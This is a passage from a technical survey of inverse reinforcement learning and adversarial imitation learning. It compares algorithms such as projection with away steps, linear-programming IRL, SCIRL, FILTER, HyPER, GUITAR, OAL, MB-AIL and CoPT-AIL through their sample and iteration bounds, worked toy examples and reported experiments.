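where d is the starting distance and C is the facial distance. To find C, take each face of the set (a corner, an edge or a higher-dimensional side), measure its distance to the mixtures of all the corners not on it, and keep the smallest result. In the robot's triangle, C is 5.66, the distance from the corridor policy to the opposite edge. Using the triangle's actual size in place of the general limit on D, the bound for a distance of 0.01 is about 410 iterations with away steps and 1.28 million without.

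C can be tiny in a large problem. Two policies that differ only in one rarely visited state have almost the same feature expectations, and if both are corners, C is no larger than the distance between those feature expectations. With 64 features, γ = 0.9 and C = 0.01, the bound for ε = 1 is about 4.5 billion iterations, compared with 6,400 for plain projection. Zahavy and colleagues leave open how to bound C from properties of the task.

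The variant was tested for 100 iterations on a 5-by-5 grid and for 50 in a driving simulator, with results averaged over ten runs of each. Away steps gave a clear advantage in both. The planner in these tests was a short run of trial-and-error learning, and the advantage grew when the planner had more computing time. This makes sense because choosing a step precisely helps little when the policies and their feature averages are imprecise.

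### Solving the problem in one go

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, avoid the loop entirely when the dynamics are available as an explicit table. Their unknowns are the occupancies x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. A set of occupancies belongs to some policy exactly when none is negative and the flow through every state balances:

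Σₐ x(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) · P(s | s′, a′),

where the second sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′, α(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P gives the dynamics. Feature expectations are weighted sums of occupancies, so the whole problem is a linear program: find the largest B such that the learner beats the expert by at least B on every feature. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for its state gives the policy. For the robot, the two features can add up to at most 8, so the best possible B is 0 and a single solve gives (6, 2).

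The result is also a single policy instead of a mixture. A robot running the projection algorithm's output might spend a whole episode in the corridor because it drew a policy that stays there. To turn any mixture into a single policy with the same return, one can average the occupancies of its policies and convert that average into a policy.

Syed and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach 95% of the expert's return, again using exact expert averages. The MWAL times are for its faster version, which plans by policy iteration.

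| Grid | Features | MWAL (seconds) | Linear program (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 35 | 8.6 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 1,402 | 11 |
| 128 × 128 | 64 | 308 | 80 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,470 | 589 |

The linear program was faster than MWAL in every test, by a factor of 2.5 on the largest grid and about 126 with 2,304 features. An iteration count alone can mislead about running time. Going from 64 to 2,304 features raises MWAL's iteration bound by a factor of 1.9, but its running time rose about fortyfold. Each iteration has to evaluate the new policy on every feature, so that work grows in proportion to the number of features.

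The linear program did worse than MWAL when the expert was poor. In a driving simulator, one expert drove fast but often hit cars and left the road. Averaged over 10,000 random reward weights, this expert's return was 8.25, the linear program's policy earned 8.84 and MWAL's earned 9.83. The linear program maximises only the smallest advantage over the expert across features. If several policies achieve that maximum, its objective does not favour those that also do better on the other features. Syed and colleagues saw the same ranking with two other experts, although the two methods have the same theoretical guarantee.

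### Turning planning into classification

Another way to avoid repeated planning is to evaluate the expert's policy once and learn the reward from its actions. Klein, Geist and colleagues do this with SCIRL, the algorithm introduced in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*. For each state and action, SCIRL estimates the feature expectations of taking that action and following the expert afterwards. It then trains a classifier to find weights that give the expert's action the highest weighted sum of feature expectations in each demonstrated state. That sum is the action's value under the reward defined by the same weights. If no single departure from the expert's policy increases the value in any state, the policy is optimal for that reward, so the classifier's weights can be used directly as reward weights.

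In the town with two roads, turning left at home and then following the expert takes 1.9 discounted minutes and passes no stop signs. Turning right takes the same time but passes 1.8 stop signs. Since the expert turns left, the weight on stop signs must be negative. On the main road, the expert drives on, which takes 1 minute, instead of turning back, which takes 2.71, so the weight on minutes must be negative too. The learner correctly infers that both weights are negative without solving a planning problem. A user who wants a policy still has to plan once at the end because, as Piot, Geist and Pietquin note in *Learning from Demonstrations*, IRL imitates the expert by optimising the reward it has inferred.

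Klein and colleagues prove that the expert's average loss under the inferred reward is at most

C_f/(1 − γ) · (ε_Q + 2γ · ε_c · R_max/(1 − γ)).

Here ε_c is the classifier's error rate, ε_Q measures the error in the estimated action values, R_max is the largest inferred reward, and C_f, which is at least 1, measures how much more often other policies can visit a state than the expert does. In the best case, with C_f = 1 and ε_Q = 0, a 1% error rate gives a bound of 1.8 when R_max = 1 and γ = 0.9. The bound describes how well the inferred reward explains the expert. Unlike the guarantees for projection and MWAL, it does not bound the learner's loss under the true reward.

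The method also needs an estimate of what follows actions the expert did not take. When only demonstrations are available, Klein and colleagues assume that any other action delays the expert by one step, which multiplies the feature expectations by γ. The classifier then ranks the expert's action highest whenever its value is positive. The assumption is reasonable if the expert is collecting rewards, but it fails in the town, where the driver is trying to limit costs. For a trip from home on the main road, the assumption requires a positive weight on minutes, and a planner using that reward would drive back and forth forever. The problem matters less in a task with no end, because adding a constant to every reward does not change the best policy.

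Klein and colleagues tested SCIRL in a highway simulator with 729 features, one for each combination of positions and speed. They gave it between 9 and 400 recorded steps and repeated each test 50 times. With about 100 steps, SCIRL matched the projection algorithm, which had the exact model and ran for 70 iterations. A plain classifier with 400 steps did worse than SCIRL with about ten. Running SCIRL once on 400 steps took about a hundredth as long as the projection algorithm's 70 iterations.

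Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013) remove even the policy evaluation in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*. Their method, CSI, first trains a classifier that scores every action and treats the scores as action values. The reward for a step is the score of the action taken minus γ times the score of the next action, and a regression extends these rewards to other states. Using only expert data and some heuristics, CSI compared well with existing methods on a highway simulator and on the mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. But the classifier compares scores only within a state, so its predictions don't change if all the scores in a state shift by the same amount, even if that amount differs between states. These shifts alter the reward by potential shaping, so CSI's reward depends partly on arbitrary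 choices made in training.

### When more iterations stop helping

In all the loops above, a learner working from demonstrations aims at the sample average of the expert's features, which differs from the true average. If μ is the learner's point, μ̂ᴱ the sample average and μᴱ the true average, the triangle inequality gives

‖μ − μᴱ‖ ≤ ‖μ − μ̂ᴱ‖ + ‖μ̂ᴱ − μᴱ‖.

The first term on the right is optimisation error, which further iterations reduce. The second is sampling error, which depends only on the demonstrations.

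Suppose the robot's learner sees 16 days of cleaning, and the expert chooses the kitchen on ten of them instead of the expected twelve. The sample average is then (5, 3), which is 1.41 from the expert's true average. A loop that matches the sample perfectly will end up that far from the expert, however many iterations it runs. This error doesn't change the return if the two rooms are equally valuable, but it lowers the return from 6 to 5 if only the kitchen matters.

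The bounds give a rough idea of when to stop. After n iterations of projection, the optimisation error is at most √k/((1 − γ)√n). With m demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng's argument limits the sampling error to √(k · ln(2k/δ)/(2m))/(1 − γ) with probability 1 − δ. The two are equal when

n = 2m/ln(2k/δ).

When the iteration and sampling errors are equal, the discount factor cancels out of the ratio of iterations n to demonstrations m, and the number of features k remains only inside the logarithm. For 64 features and 95% confidence, n is about a quarter of m. With 100,000 demonstrations, both errors are about 0.5 after 25,500 iterations. Running four times as many iterations reduces the total bound from 1 to 0.75, and no number of iterations can bring it below 0.5. With 1,000 demonstrations, the sampling error alone is 5, so going from 1,600 to 6,400 iterations reduces the total only from 7 to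 6.

Away steps and linear programming reach the sampling limit sooner but do not lower it.

Since both bounds are loose, measuring the errors is a better guide in practice. The loop computes its distance to the sample average. To roughly estimate the sampling error of the full sample, one can split the demonstrations into two equal groups and take half the distance between their feature averages. Running the loop until its error is much smaller than this estimate has little benefit.

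A loop with a fixed stopping threshold can run forever if no mixture of policies comes that close to the sample average. If the robot reached the rooms unusually quickly on the recorded days, the average could be (6.5, 2.1), which lies outside the triangle. The nearest mixture is 0.42 away, so a loop with a threshold of 0.1 would never stop. A safer test compares the newly planned policy with the current mixture under the current weights. When the new policy scores hardly any better, the mixture is about as close to the sample average as it can get.

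## The cost of learning when the dynamics are unknown

The iteration bounds limit the number of planning problems, which a learner that knows the dynamics can solve without acting in the environment. A learner that doesn't know the dynamics has to find the policy with the highest return under its current reward estimate by trial and error. Each planning step therefore becomes a reinforcement-learning problem, and the learner has to solve a new one whenever the estimate changes.

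Trial and error is slow when rewards are rare, because the learner must come across a reward by chance before it can learn to earn it again. In IRL, much of this search is avoidable because the demonstrations show where the expert goes. But the standard loop uses them only to update the reward, not to train the policy.

### One reward among a million leaves

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that the standard loop can need exponentially many interactions. Their example is a tree with A branches at each junction and T junctions on the way to each leaf. The expert always takes the leftmost branch, and each candidate reward is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else. An episode that ends at the wrong leaf earns nothing and gives no information about which other leaf has the reward, so the learner may have to try them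 all. Getting within half of the best return takes on the order of Aᵀ interactions, and with two branches Aᵀ is about a million when T is 20 and a trillion when T is 40.

*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) argues that GAIL still has to solve the hard search problem at least once, even though it makes only a small policy update in each iteration. A poor guess at the reward adds to the work. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how a half-trained reward can favour a random leaf that the expert never visits, so the learner has to search the whole tree to find it.

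The result applies to the loop, not to imitation in general. One demonstration shows the whole path to the expert's leaf, so behavioural cloning would solve this tree without running any episodes of its own.

### Starting from the expert's states

Swamy and colleagues avoid the search by resetting the learner to states from the demonstrations. One of their algorithms, MMDP, learns a separate policy for each time step, beginning with the last. In the 20-step tree, the learner starts at the expert's final junction and tries both branches. It then starts one junction earlier and tries both branches, following the policy it has already learned when it reaches the final junction. Repeating this for all 20 junctions takes 40 tries, instead of a search through a million leaves.

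If the guessed reward is at a leaf far from the expert's path, this procedure won't find it. That does no harm, because the expert doesn't collect that reward either, and the learner only has to do as well as the expert under each guess. The loop keeps choosing rewards under which the expert scores higher than the learner, so a learner that does as well as the expert under all of them also does as well under the true reward.

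In general, each of the T stages requires on the order of T³A² · ln(|Π||F|/δ)/ε² interactions, where Π is the set of policies, F is the set of candidate rewards and ε is the error allowed at that stage. This is polynomial in T but still large. The final loss can be as high as εT², so keeping it below 0.5 requires ε = 0.5/T². With that ε, and ignoring constants, the bound for the two-branch tree is smaller than the number of leaves only beyond about 57 steps.

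The factor of T² comes from the resets. Suppose the learner errs one time in ten at the first of 100 steps, never errs again, and loses 1 per step after an error. Nearly all its training starts come after the first step, where it makes no errors, so its average training error is only 0.1%. But every real episode begins at the first step, so the expected loss is about 10 out of 100. The standard loop trains from the true starting states, where this mistake is easy to detect, and its loss grows only in proportion to T.

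Behavioural cloning has the same worst case, but MMDP can account for which mistakes matter. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a three-row grid in which the goal is to avoid the bottom row and the expert always stays in the middle. Suppose the policy already learned for the second step sometimes slips down a row. A cloned policy would go straight at the first step, as the expert does, and a slip would then take it to the bottom row. MMDP tries the alternatives and finds that it incurs no loss if it moves up first, because a slip then only takes it back to the middle.

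Swamy and colleagues' practical method, FILTER, starts some training episodes from expert states and the rest from the normal starting point. The loss is at most the smaller of the two separate bounds, and they explain that a stronger guarantee for the mixture is hard to prove. They tested FILTER on five simulated-robot tasks with 25 demonstrations each, and it learned faster than the same kind of IRL without resets on four of them. Starting half the episodes from expert states worked best for locomotion, while starting all of them from expert states worked better in mazes, where finding the goal is harder.

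All of this assumes that the learner can start from any recorded state. Most simulators allow this, but nobody can place a real car in the middle of a junction at 50 kilometres an hour. The analysis also assumes that the expert's distribution over states is known, which would take unlimited demonstrations.

### Mixing expert data into policy training

Ren and colleagues also have the learner compete only with the expert, but they drop the resets. They prove that the imitation gap is at most the learner's average shortfall against the expert under the guessed rewards, plus H times an error term that shrinks as the reward updates continue. Any reinforcement-learning method that keeps the shortfall small works, even if it never finds the best policy for any of the guessed rewards.

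HyPE adds recorded expert steps to the learner's own experience whenever it estimates how good an action is, so the learner has examples of well-rewarded behaviour from the start. With M policy updates per guess, the shortfall is of order H²/√M. Keeping it to a tenth of the maximum return in a 100-step task therefore takes about a million updates, ignoring constants. The bound requires the learner's class of value functions to be closed under the planning update and the environment to have a certain low-dimensional structure. Without such assumptions, there is no proof that the expert data reduces the number of episodes.

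HyPER, the second method, fits a model of the dynamics to both kinds of data and performs the resets inside the model. It searches in the model and only has to run its policies in the real environment. The bound on its loss includes a term 2√ε_M · H², where ε_M is the model's average error. For H = 100, ε_M must be below 0.00000025 to keep that term under 10. Real models are far less accurate than this, so the good results below are better evidence for HyPER than the bound is.

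On the locomotion tasks, Ren and colleagues gave every method 64 demonstrations. Cloning can match the expert with this much data, so they also replaced some of the learner's actions with random ones. Both new methods reached expert performance sooner than the alternatives, including FILTER. HyPER ran for only 150,000 steps, while the other methods ran for a million.

The harder test was a large maze that a simulated four-legged robot must walk through. Every earlier interactive method scored zero. HyPE made some progress but did worse than plain cloning until Ren and colleagues added resets. HyPER beat cloning without using real resets, and it needed only about a tenth as much interaction to match cloning as HyPE with resets did. FILTER, which uses resets, was among the methods that scored zero, so resets alone were not enough in this maze. Swamy and colleagues had reported record maze scores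 for FILTER, but according to Ren and colleagues, those scores also came from mixing expert data into training, which the earlier paper doesn't mention.

Storing expert steps alongside the learner's own is a simple change to an existing program. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested this change on four simulated robot tasks. The learner recovered 90% of the expert's performance after 140 to 299 rounds of 5,000 steps each, or 0.7 to 1.5 million steps. It converged much faster than it did without the expert data.

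### When the learner cannot do what the expert does

These guarantees assume that the learner's class of policies contains the expert's. This fails, for example, when a robot has worse sensors or weaker joints than its teacher. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* applies a lower bound from general reinforcement learning to this case. In some problems with up to 2ᴴ candidate policies, any algorithm needs about as many queries as there are policies, even if it can look up the value of taking each action and then following the expert.

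If the dynamics are known, the same paper's tournament method needs a number of demonstrations that grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, so demonstrations are not the obstacle. But the method compares every pair of policies, so a million candidates require about half a trillion comparisons.

To get around the lower bound, the paper measures how flexible the policy class is. For any policy in the class and any candidate reward, a completely free learner could choose the action in each expert state that improves most on that policy. The policy completeness error, ε_Π, is the free learner's average improvement minus the largest average improvement available within the class, for the worst combination of policy and reward. Suppose a sensor cannot distinguish two equally common junctions, where the best turns are opposite and each gains 0.1 over a coin toss. A free learner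 gains 0.1 on average and a learner relying on the sensor gains nothing, so ε_Π is at least 0.1.

The paper's algorithm, GUITAR, alternates reward updates with policy training from expert states. With unlimited demonstrations, its imitation gap is at most

H·ε_Π + H²·ε + H·√(ln|R|/n),

where ε is the error in policy training, R is the set of candidate rewards and n is the number of reward updates. The paper describes the errors as no longer compounding, since ε_Π counts as a constant and setting ε = 1/H makes the middle term linear in H. However, the most a learner can lose is also H. With ε = 1/H, the middle term alone equals that maximum, and the bound says nothing. To limit the total loss to a fraction of the maximum return, ε_Π has to be well below 1 and ε well below 1/H.

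A limited learner also shouldn't always start training from the expert's states. The paper gives the example of a humanoid robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but cannot reach that point. Practicing from there can be useless or even harmful. The remedy is to add starting states from a policy the robot can carry out, for example from recordings of a less skilled robot of the same build. In maze tests where a barrier blocked the expert's route for the learner only, adding these states improved performance.

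The additional data helps only if it adequately covers the states the expert visits. *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, an earlier draft of the work by Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, gives an explicit condition that depends on C_B, the largest ratio, over all states, of the expert's visit frequency to the other policy's. For example, with 100 expert steps, 9,900 additional steps and classes for which 2·ln(|Π||R|/δ) is 100, the additional data improves the bound only if C_B is below about 1.8. A single state that the expert visits twice as often as the other policy would violate this condition.

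The draft's experiments test learning from very small samples. Espinosa Dice and colleagues used 100 recorded expert steps for each of the Ant and Humanoid tasks, 300 for Walker and 600 for Hopper, all less than one full demonstration. For a maze task, they used one successful run of 1,000 steps. GUITAR outperformed FILTER and standard IRL on four of the five tasks, but it also had data that those two lacked, recorded from the expert's policy with 5% or 25% random actions. These data are closer to the expert's behavior than most suboptimal data would be. A fairer comparison is with a policy trained by behavioral cloning on both datasets, because it had the same information as GUITAR.

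These tests replaced true resets with a cloned policy that brought the learner to a suitable state before the learner took over. FILTER lost its advantage over standard IRL on Ant, Humanoid and Walker, where the cloned policy was poor.

### Exploring on purpose

Another approach is to explore systematically and prove how many episodes this takes. The OAL algorithm of Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021, *Online Apprenticeship Learning*) runs one episode per iteration and then makes one small update to the policy and one to the reward, so it never solves a whole reinforcement-learning problem. OAL is optimistic, meaning that it adds a bonus to rarely tried actions, which steers the policy towards them until it has enough data to predict where they lead.

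For S states and A actions, their bound on the total shortfall over K episodes is of order

√(H⁴S²AK) + K·√(H³SA/N).

Dividing by K gives the average imitation gap. The first term then shrinks as 1/√K. The second no longer depends on K, since it is the error from having only N demonstrations.

An earlier analysis by Abbeel and Ng concluded that an imitator need not explore, but Shani and colleagues point out that it relied on many demonstrations, on the order of 1/ε³, and needed about 1/ε⁵ interactions. They also ran OAL with and without exploration bonuses on a small problem, 400 times for each number of demonstrations. The bonuses reduced the shortfall every time, even when the learner had first estimated the dynamics from the expert's data.

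Their neural-network version keeps the small alternating updates but omits the bonuses. With ten demonstrations on simulated-robot tasks, it did at least as well as GAIL. A reward that was a weighted sum of features worked almost as well as a neural-network reward.

Later methods extend the guarantees to problems with too many states to list. *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the dynamics and the reward are both linear in d known features. OPT-AIL (2024) works with general classes of rewards and value functions. MB-AIL, by Li and colleagues, learns a model of the dynamics. In the table, ε is the allowed loss as a fraction of the largest possible return. The table omits constants, logarithmic factors and terms that matter less at small ε.

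| Method | Assumptions | Demonstrations | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAL | Finite states and actions, any bounded reward | HSA/ε² | H²S²A/ε² |
| Liu and colleagues | Dynamics and reward linear in d features | Hd²/ε² | H²d³/ε² |
| OPT-AIL | Reward class R, value-function class Q | log\|R\|/ε² | H²·D·log(\|R\|\|Q\|)/ε² |
| MB-AIL | R contains the reward, model class P contains the dynamics | σ_E²·log\|R\|/ε² | (1 + σ²·(D·log\|P\| + log\|R\|))/ε² |

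D limits how often the learner can still predict a new observation badly, and the last two methods define it somewhat differently. σ_E² is the variance of the expert's return, and σ² is the largest variance under any policy the learner might run. Zhou and colleagues reduce both requirements to 1/ε, but for a regularised version of the imitation gap.

OAL's guarantee doesn't show that interaction reduces the number of demonstrations needed. With 1,000 states, two actions, 100 steps and ε = 0.1, it requires 20 million demonstrations, while the log-loss bound for cloning a deterministic expert is about 5.5 million, even with a separate policy for each step. OAL allows any reward in any state, so it must learn as much about the reward as cloning must learn about the policy. Interaction does reduce the number needed when the class of rewards is small. Li and colleagues note that with only one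 candidate reward, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations.

MB-AIL adjusts the reward after each episode so that the expert scores higher than the learner's earlier policies. It then keeps every model of the dynamics that fits the observed transitions nearly as well as the best one. From these, it picks the combination of model and policy with the highest predicted return. If that prediction is too high, running the policy produces data that rules out the model.

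The variance terms make the guarantee tighter when outcomes are predictable. For log|R| = 300 and ε = 0.1, the demonstration requirement, including a lower-order term of log|R|/ε, is about 10,500 at the largest possible variance, 0.25. If the return typically varies by only a tenth of its maximum, the variance is 0.01 and the requirement drops to 3,300. If nothing is random, the number of demonstrations needed grows only as 1/ε, but the number of episodes still grows as 1/ε² because of how MB-AIL updates the reward.

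Cloning keeps its 1/ε rate for a deterministic expert even when the dynamics are random. MB-AIL loses that rate because it has to estimate how often the expert reaches each state, and random dynamics make those estimates noisy.

Li and colleagues describe MB-AIL as optimal in its use of interaction, up to logarithmic factors, when demonstrations are few. Their lower bound on the number of episodes is of order σ²·(log|P|)²·e⁻ᴺ/ε². The factor e⁻ᴺ is already below 0.00005 with ten demonstrations, so the optimality claim can apply only when there are very few.

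Their experiments used 64 demonstrations per task and averaged three runs. The returns were as follows.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

The Humanoid result is striking, but MB-AIL and OPT-AIL differ little on the other two tasks. The cloning scores are surprisingly low for 64 demonstrations. Ren and colleagues said cloning could match the expert with that many, so Li and colleagues' clones may not have been well tuned.

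### Pretraining the policy and the reward

Several groups have tried the simplest way to save episodes, which is to clone the expert first and start the adversarial loop from the clone. They found little benefit, because the policy gets worse almost as soon as the loop begins. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trace the problem to the reward the loop starts with.

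They analyse a loop that runs for K rounds and changes the policy by a small step of size η in each. The imitation gap is at most the sum of

- a reward error, (1/K) · [(expert's return − initial policy's return under the true reward) − (the same difference under the initial reward)],
- a policy error, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the initial policy's actions, added up over the episode and divided by ηK,
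- a sampling error of order H·√(SA/N), and
- a term ηH³/2 for the size of the steps.

Cloning reduces the policy error but not the reward error, because the loop still starts from a random reward. Under a random reward, a good policy scores no better than many bad ones, and the first updates move it towards whatever behaviour happens to score highly.

A better starting reward seems to require knowing the true reward, which demonstrations cannot reveal. But the reward error involves only differences between the returns of two policies, and potential shaping leaves those unchanged, since it shifts the returns of all policies from a given start by the same amount. Any shaped version of the true reward will therefore do. Xu and colleagues show that a soft-optimal expert supplies one. With an entropy bonus of strength 1 and no discounting, the log-probability of its action is

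log π(a|s) = r(s,a) − V(s) + E[V(s′)],

which is the true reward shaped by the soft-optimal value V.

Suppose a soft-optimal driver in the town turns left at home nine times in ten. The log-probabilities are −0.11 for left and −2.30 for right. Under the true reward, both turns earn −1, and the penalty for the stop signs comes a minute later. The shaped reward applies that penalty at the turn itself, so the learner doesn't have to explore the side street to discover it.

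Xu and colleagues' method, CoPT-AIL, trains one clone and uses it as both the starting policy and, through its log-probabilities, the starting reward. A clone that drifts off course when it acts can still provide a useful reward, because the reward uses only its single-step predictions. They prove that, with this starting reward, the reward error is of order C·S·A·H²/(KN), up to logarithmic factors, where C is the largest ratio between how often the clone and the expert visit the same state.

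This theorem applies only when the states and actions are few enough to list and the expert is soft-optimal. The loop computes action values and the learner's average behaviour exactly in every round, so K counts rounds rather than episodes, and the bound leaves out the episodes needed for exploration. Xu and colleagues report a better bound than OAL's given enough demonstrations, but the rate they quote for OAL is lower than the one Shani and colleagues prove for unknown dynamics. C can also be huge. If reaching a remote state requires five unlikely actions, each of which the expert takes 1% of the time and the clone 5%, the clone gets there 3,125 times as often as the expert.

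The bound also gives less support to the explanation than Xu and colleagues suggest. When rewards are between 0 and 1, each of the two return differences is at most H, so the reward error cannot exceed 2H/K however bad the starting reward is. After 1,000 rounds of a 100-step task, that limit is 0.2 out of 100. The theorem gives a tighter limit only when the number of demonstrations, N, exceeds about C·S·A·H/2, which is at least 20,000 for 100 states, four actions and 100 steps. A poor starting reward can matter a good deal in early rounds, as Xu and colleagues stress, but the bound doesn't show that it dominates for long.

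The experiments are more convincing. Xu and colleagues compared CoPT-AIL with six other methods, including FILTER and HyPE, on eight simulated control tasks, with three runs of each. CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as the best of them on all eight tasks, and on four it needed clearly fewer interactions to come close to expert performance. They also ran the same loop with no pretraining and with only the policy pretrained. With only the policy pretrained, learning was about as slow as with no pretraining, and it was unstable on two tasks. Adding the log-probability reward made learning faster and steadier, most clearly on two walking-robot tasks.

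## How regularisation gives faster rates

CoPT-AIL can take its starting reward from a clone because a soft-optimal expert maximises return plus an entropy bonus. Adding the same bonus to the learner's objective also changes how quickly errors shrink. The older feature-matching bounds fall as 1/√n in the number n of demonstrations, while several papers from 2025 and 2026 prove error bounds for regularised IRL that fall as 1/n. Most of these newer bounds are on quantities other than return, and converting them into bounds on return often brings back the slower rate.

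### A loss with curvature

As in the older methods, suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of k features. For weights θ, let J*(θ) be the highest regularised return that any policy can achieve, which is the maximum over policies π of

θ·μ(π) + β·entropy(π).

Here μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations, entropy(π) is the expected entropy of its action choices added up over the episode, and β is the strength of the bonus. The learner chooses θ to minimise

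L̂(θ) = J*(θ) − θ·μ̂ᴱ,

where μ̂ᴱ is the average of the features over the n demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call this min-max IRL, since the learner minimises the largest advantage that any policy has over the expert. GAIL builds on the same formulation.

A small change in θ changes the regularised return of the current best policy, and it also changes which policy is best. The second effect is negligible because the current policy already maximises the regularised return, so small changes to the policy barely affect it. The gradient of J* is therefore μ(π_θ), the feature expectations of the soft-optimal policy for θ, and the gradient of the loss is μ(π_θ) − μ̂ᴱ. At the minimum this gradient is zero, so the learner's feature expectations match those of the demonstrations.

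Without the bonus, the loss has flat regions, because the best policy in a finite problem stays the same over a range of weights and the slope doesn't change within that range. In the town with two roads, stop-sign weights of −0.01 and −1 both give a loss of zero, so minimising the loss cannot determine which to choose. With the bonus, the policy responds to every change in a weight that affects behaviour, so the loss curves around its minimum.

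### One weight and two roads

Suppose a driver chooses between a road on the left and one on the right that takes a minute longer. The only feature is the number of minutes saved, which is 1 for left and 0 for right, and θ is the value of a minute. With β = 1, a soft-optimal driver turns left with probability P = e^θ/(1 + e^θ). If a share p̂ of the demonstrations turn left, the loss is

L̂(θ) = ln(1 + e^θ) − θ·p̂.

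Its slope is P − p̂, and its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is P(1 − P).

Suppose the true weight is 2.2, so the driver turns left 90% of the time and the curvature is 0.09. With 100 demonstrations, p̂ is typically off by 0.03. To match p̂, the learner has to move θ about 0.03/0.09 = 0.33 away from the true weight. Measured on unlimited data, the loss there would be about ½ × 0.09 × 0.33² = 0.005 higher than at the true weight.

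In general, a feature error e leads to a weight error of e/c and an excess loss of e²/(2c), where c is the curvature. Since e falls as 1/√n, the excess loss and the squared weight error both fall as 1/n.

When the expert is soft-optimal, the excess loss equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the expert's distribution over trajectories to the learner's.

### The bound for many features

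With k weights, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use it to weight the squared error in θ. Once n is large enough, they prove that this weighted error is at most of order

d*·ln(1/δ)/n + B²·ln²(1/δ)/(λn²)

with probability at least 1 − δ. B is the largest possible length of a demonstration's total feature vector, and λ is the smallest curvature in any direction. The bound on the KL divergence is the same expression divided by β, plus the divergence that would remain with the best weights in the class if the expert is not soft-optimal for any of them.

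The effective dimension d* measures the variance of the expert's feature totals relative to the curvature. In the two-road example, both are 0.09, so d* is 1. For a soft-optimal expert with k features, d* is βk if neither the starting state nor any transition is random. In large samples, the average KL divergence is then about k/(2n), or 0.005 for ten features and 1,000 demonstrations. This estimate does not depend on episode length, although episode length can still affect B and the number of demonstrations the theorem requires.

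That minimum is necessary because the curvature changes with θ. If the driver turns left 99.9% of the time, a sample of 100 demonstrations has a 90% chance of containing no right turns. Without a right turn in the sample, the loss keeps falling as θ grows, so the estimate rises to whatever cap the designer has set. The proof has to rule this out by showing that the estimate stays close enough to the true weight for the curvature to be similar at both. At 95% confidence, the proof's constants require about 820 demonstrations if the driver turns left 90% of the time and about 74,000 if the driver turns left 99.9% of the time.

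Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a second version of the bound that has no minimum but has larger constants. If the designer caps the weight at 10 in this example, the KL bound is 20 times as large and the bound on the squared weight error is 400 times as large.

Unlike some earlier work on recovering rewards, the theorem does not require the expert to visit every state often. Rarely visited states still matter through λ. If a weight affects only a junction that one trip in a thousand reaches, the curvature in that direction is about a thousand times smaller than if every trip reached it, and the minimum number of demonstrations grows by at least the same factor.

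A lower bound shows that the rate is the best possible for deterministic dynamics. Even if the learner knows that the expert's weights lie in an arbitrarily small region, for every estimator there are weights in that region that give a squared error of order βk/n or more with probability at least one half. This matches the upper bound in its dependence on β, k and n. But the constant in the lower bound is only about 0.00014, so the two bounds together do not give a usable estimate of the number of demonstrations needed.

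Curvature speeds up the learning loop as well. If the learner knows the dynamics and can solve the regularised planning problem exactly, gradient descent removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error in each iteration. Loops that update the reward and policy in small alternating steps have weaker guarantees. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound for such loops falls as 1/√K after K iterations, so matching a statistical error of 1/n takes on the order of n² iterations, or a million for 1,000 demonstrations.

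### Estimating the policy first

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* reaches a similar rate by cloning the expert and then computing a reward from the clone. Like CoPT-AIL, it starts from the log-probabilities of the cloned policy π̂, but multiplies them by β. Among the rewards that differ from these only by potential shaping, it selects the one with the smallest mean square over the states and actions the expert visits.

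Suppose the driver repeatedly faces the same choice between two roads. The log-probabilities of left and right are −0.11 and −2.30. The selected reward is 0.22 for left and −1.98 for right, which keeps the difference of 2.2 and makes the driver's average reward zero. A driver whose true rewards were −1 and −3.2 would lead to the same selected reward.

This selection step is an orthogonal projection, which cannot enlarge an error, so the error in the reward is no larger than the error in β·ln π̂. The statistical problem therefore reduces to estimating the policy. If the policy class has D parameters and contains the expert's policy, the squared reward error is at most of order D·τ/N, up to logarithmic factors. Here N is the number of steps in one long recording, and τ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which the recording no longer depends on where it started. In this bound,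 10,000 steps with a mixing time of 50 are equivalent to about 200 independent steps.

The error falls much more slowly when the model has no fixed number of parameters. If the learner assumes only that the expert's action values are smooth functions of m state variables, with s derivatives, the squared error falls as N^(−2s/(2s + m)), up to logarithmic factors. With two derivatives, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data for two state variables and a million times as much for 20. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent, which holds even if the learner knows the shaping term. The slow rate therefore comes from the difficulty of estimating a policy in many dimensions, and no convention for choosing among equivalent rewards can remove it.

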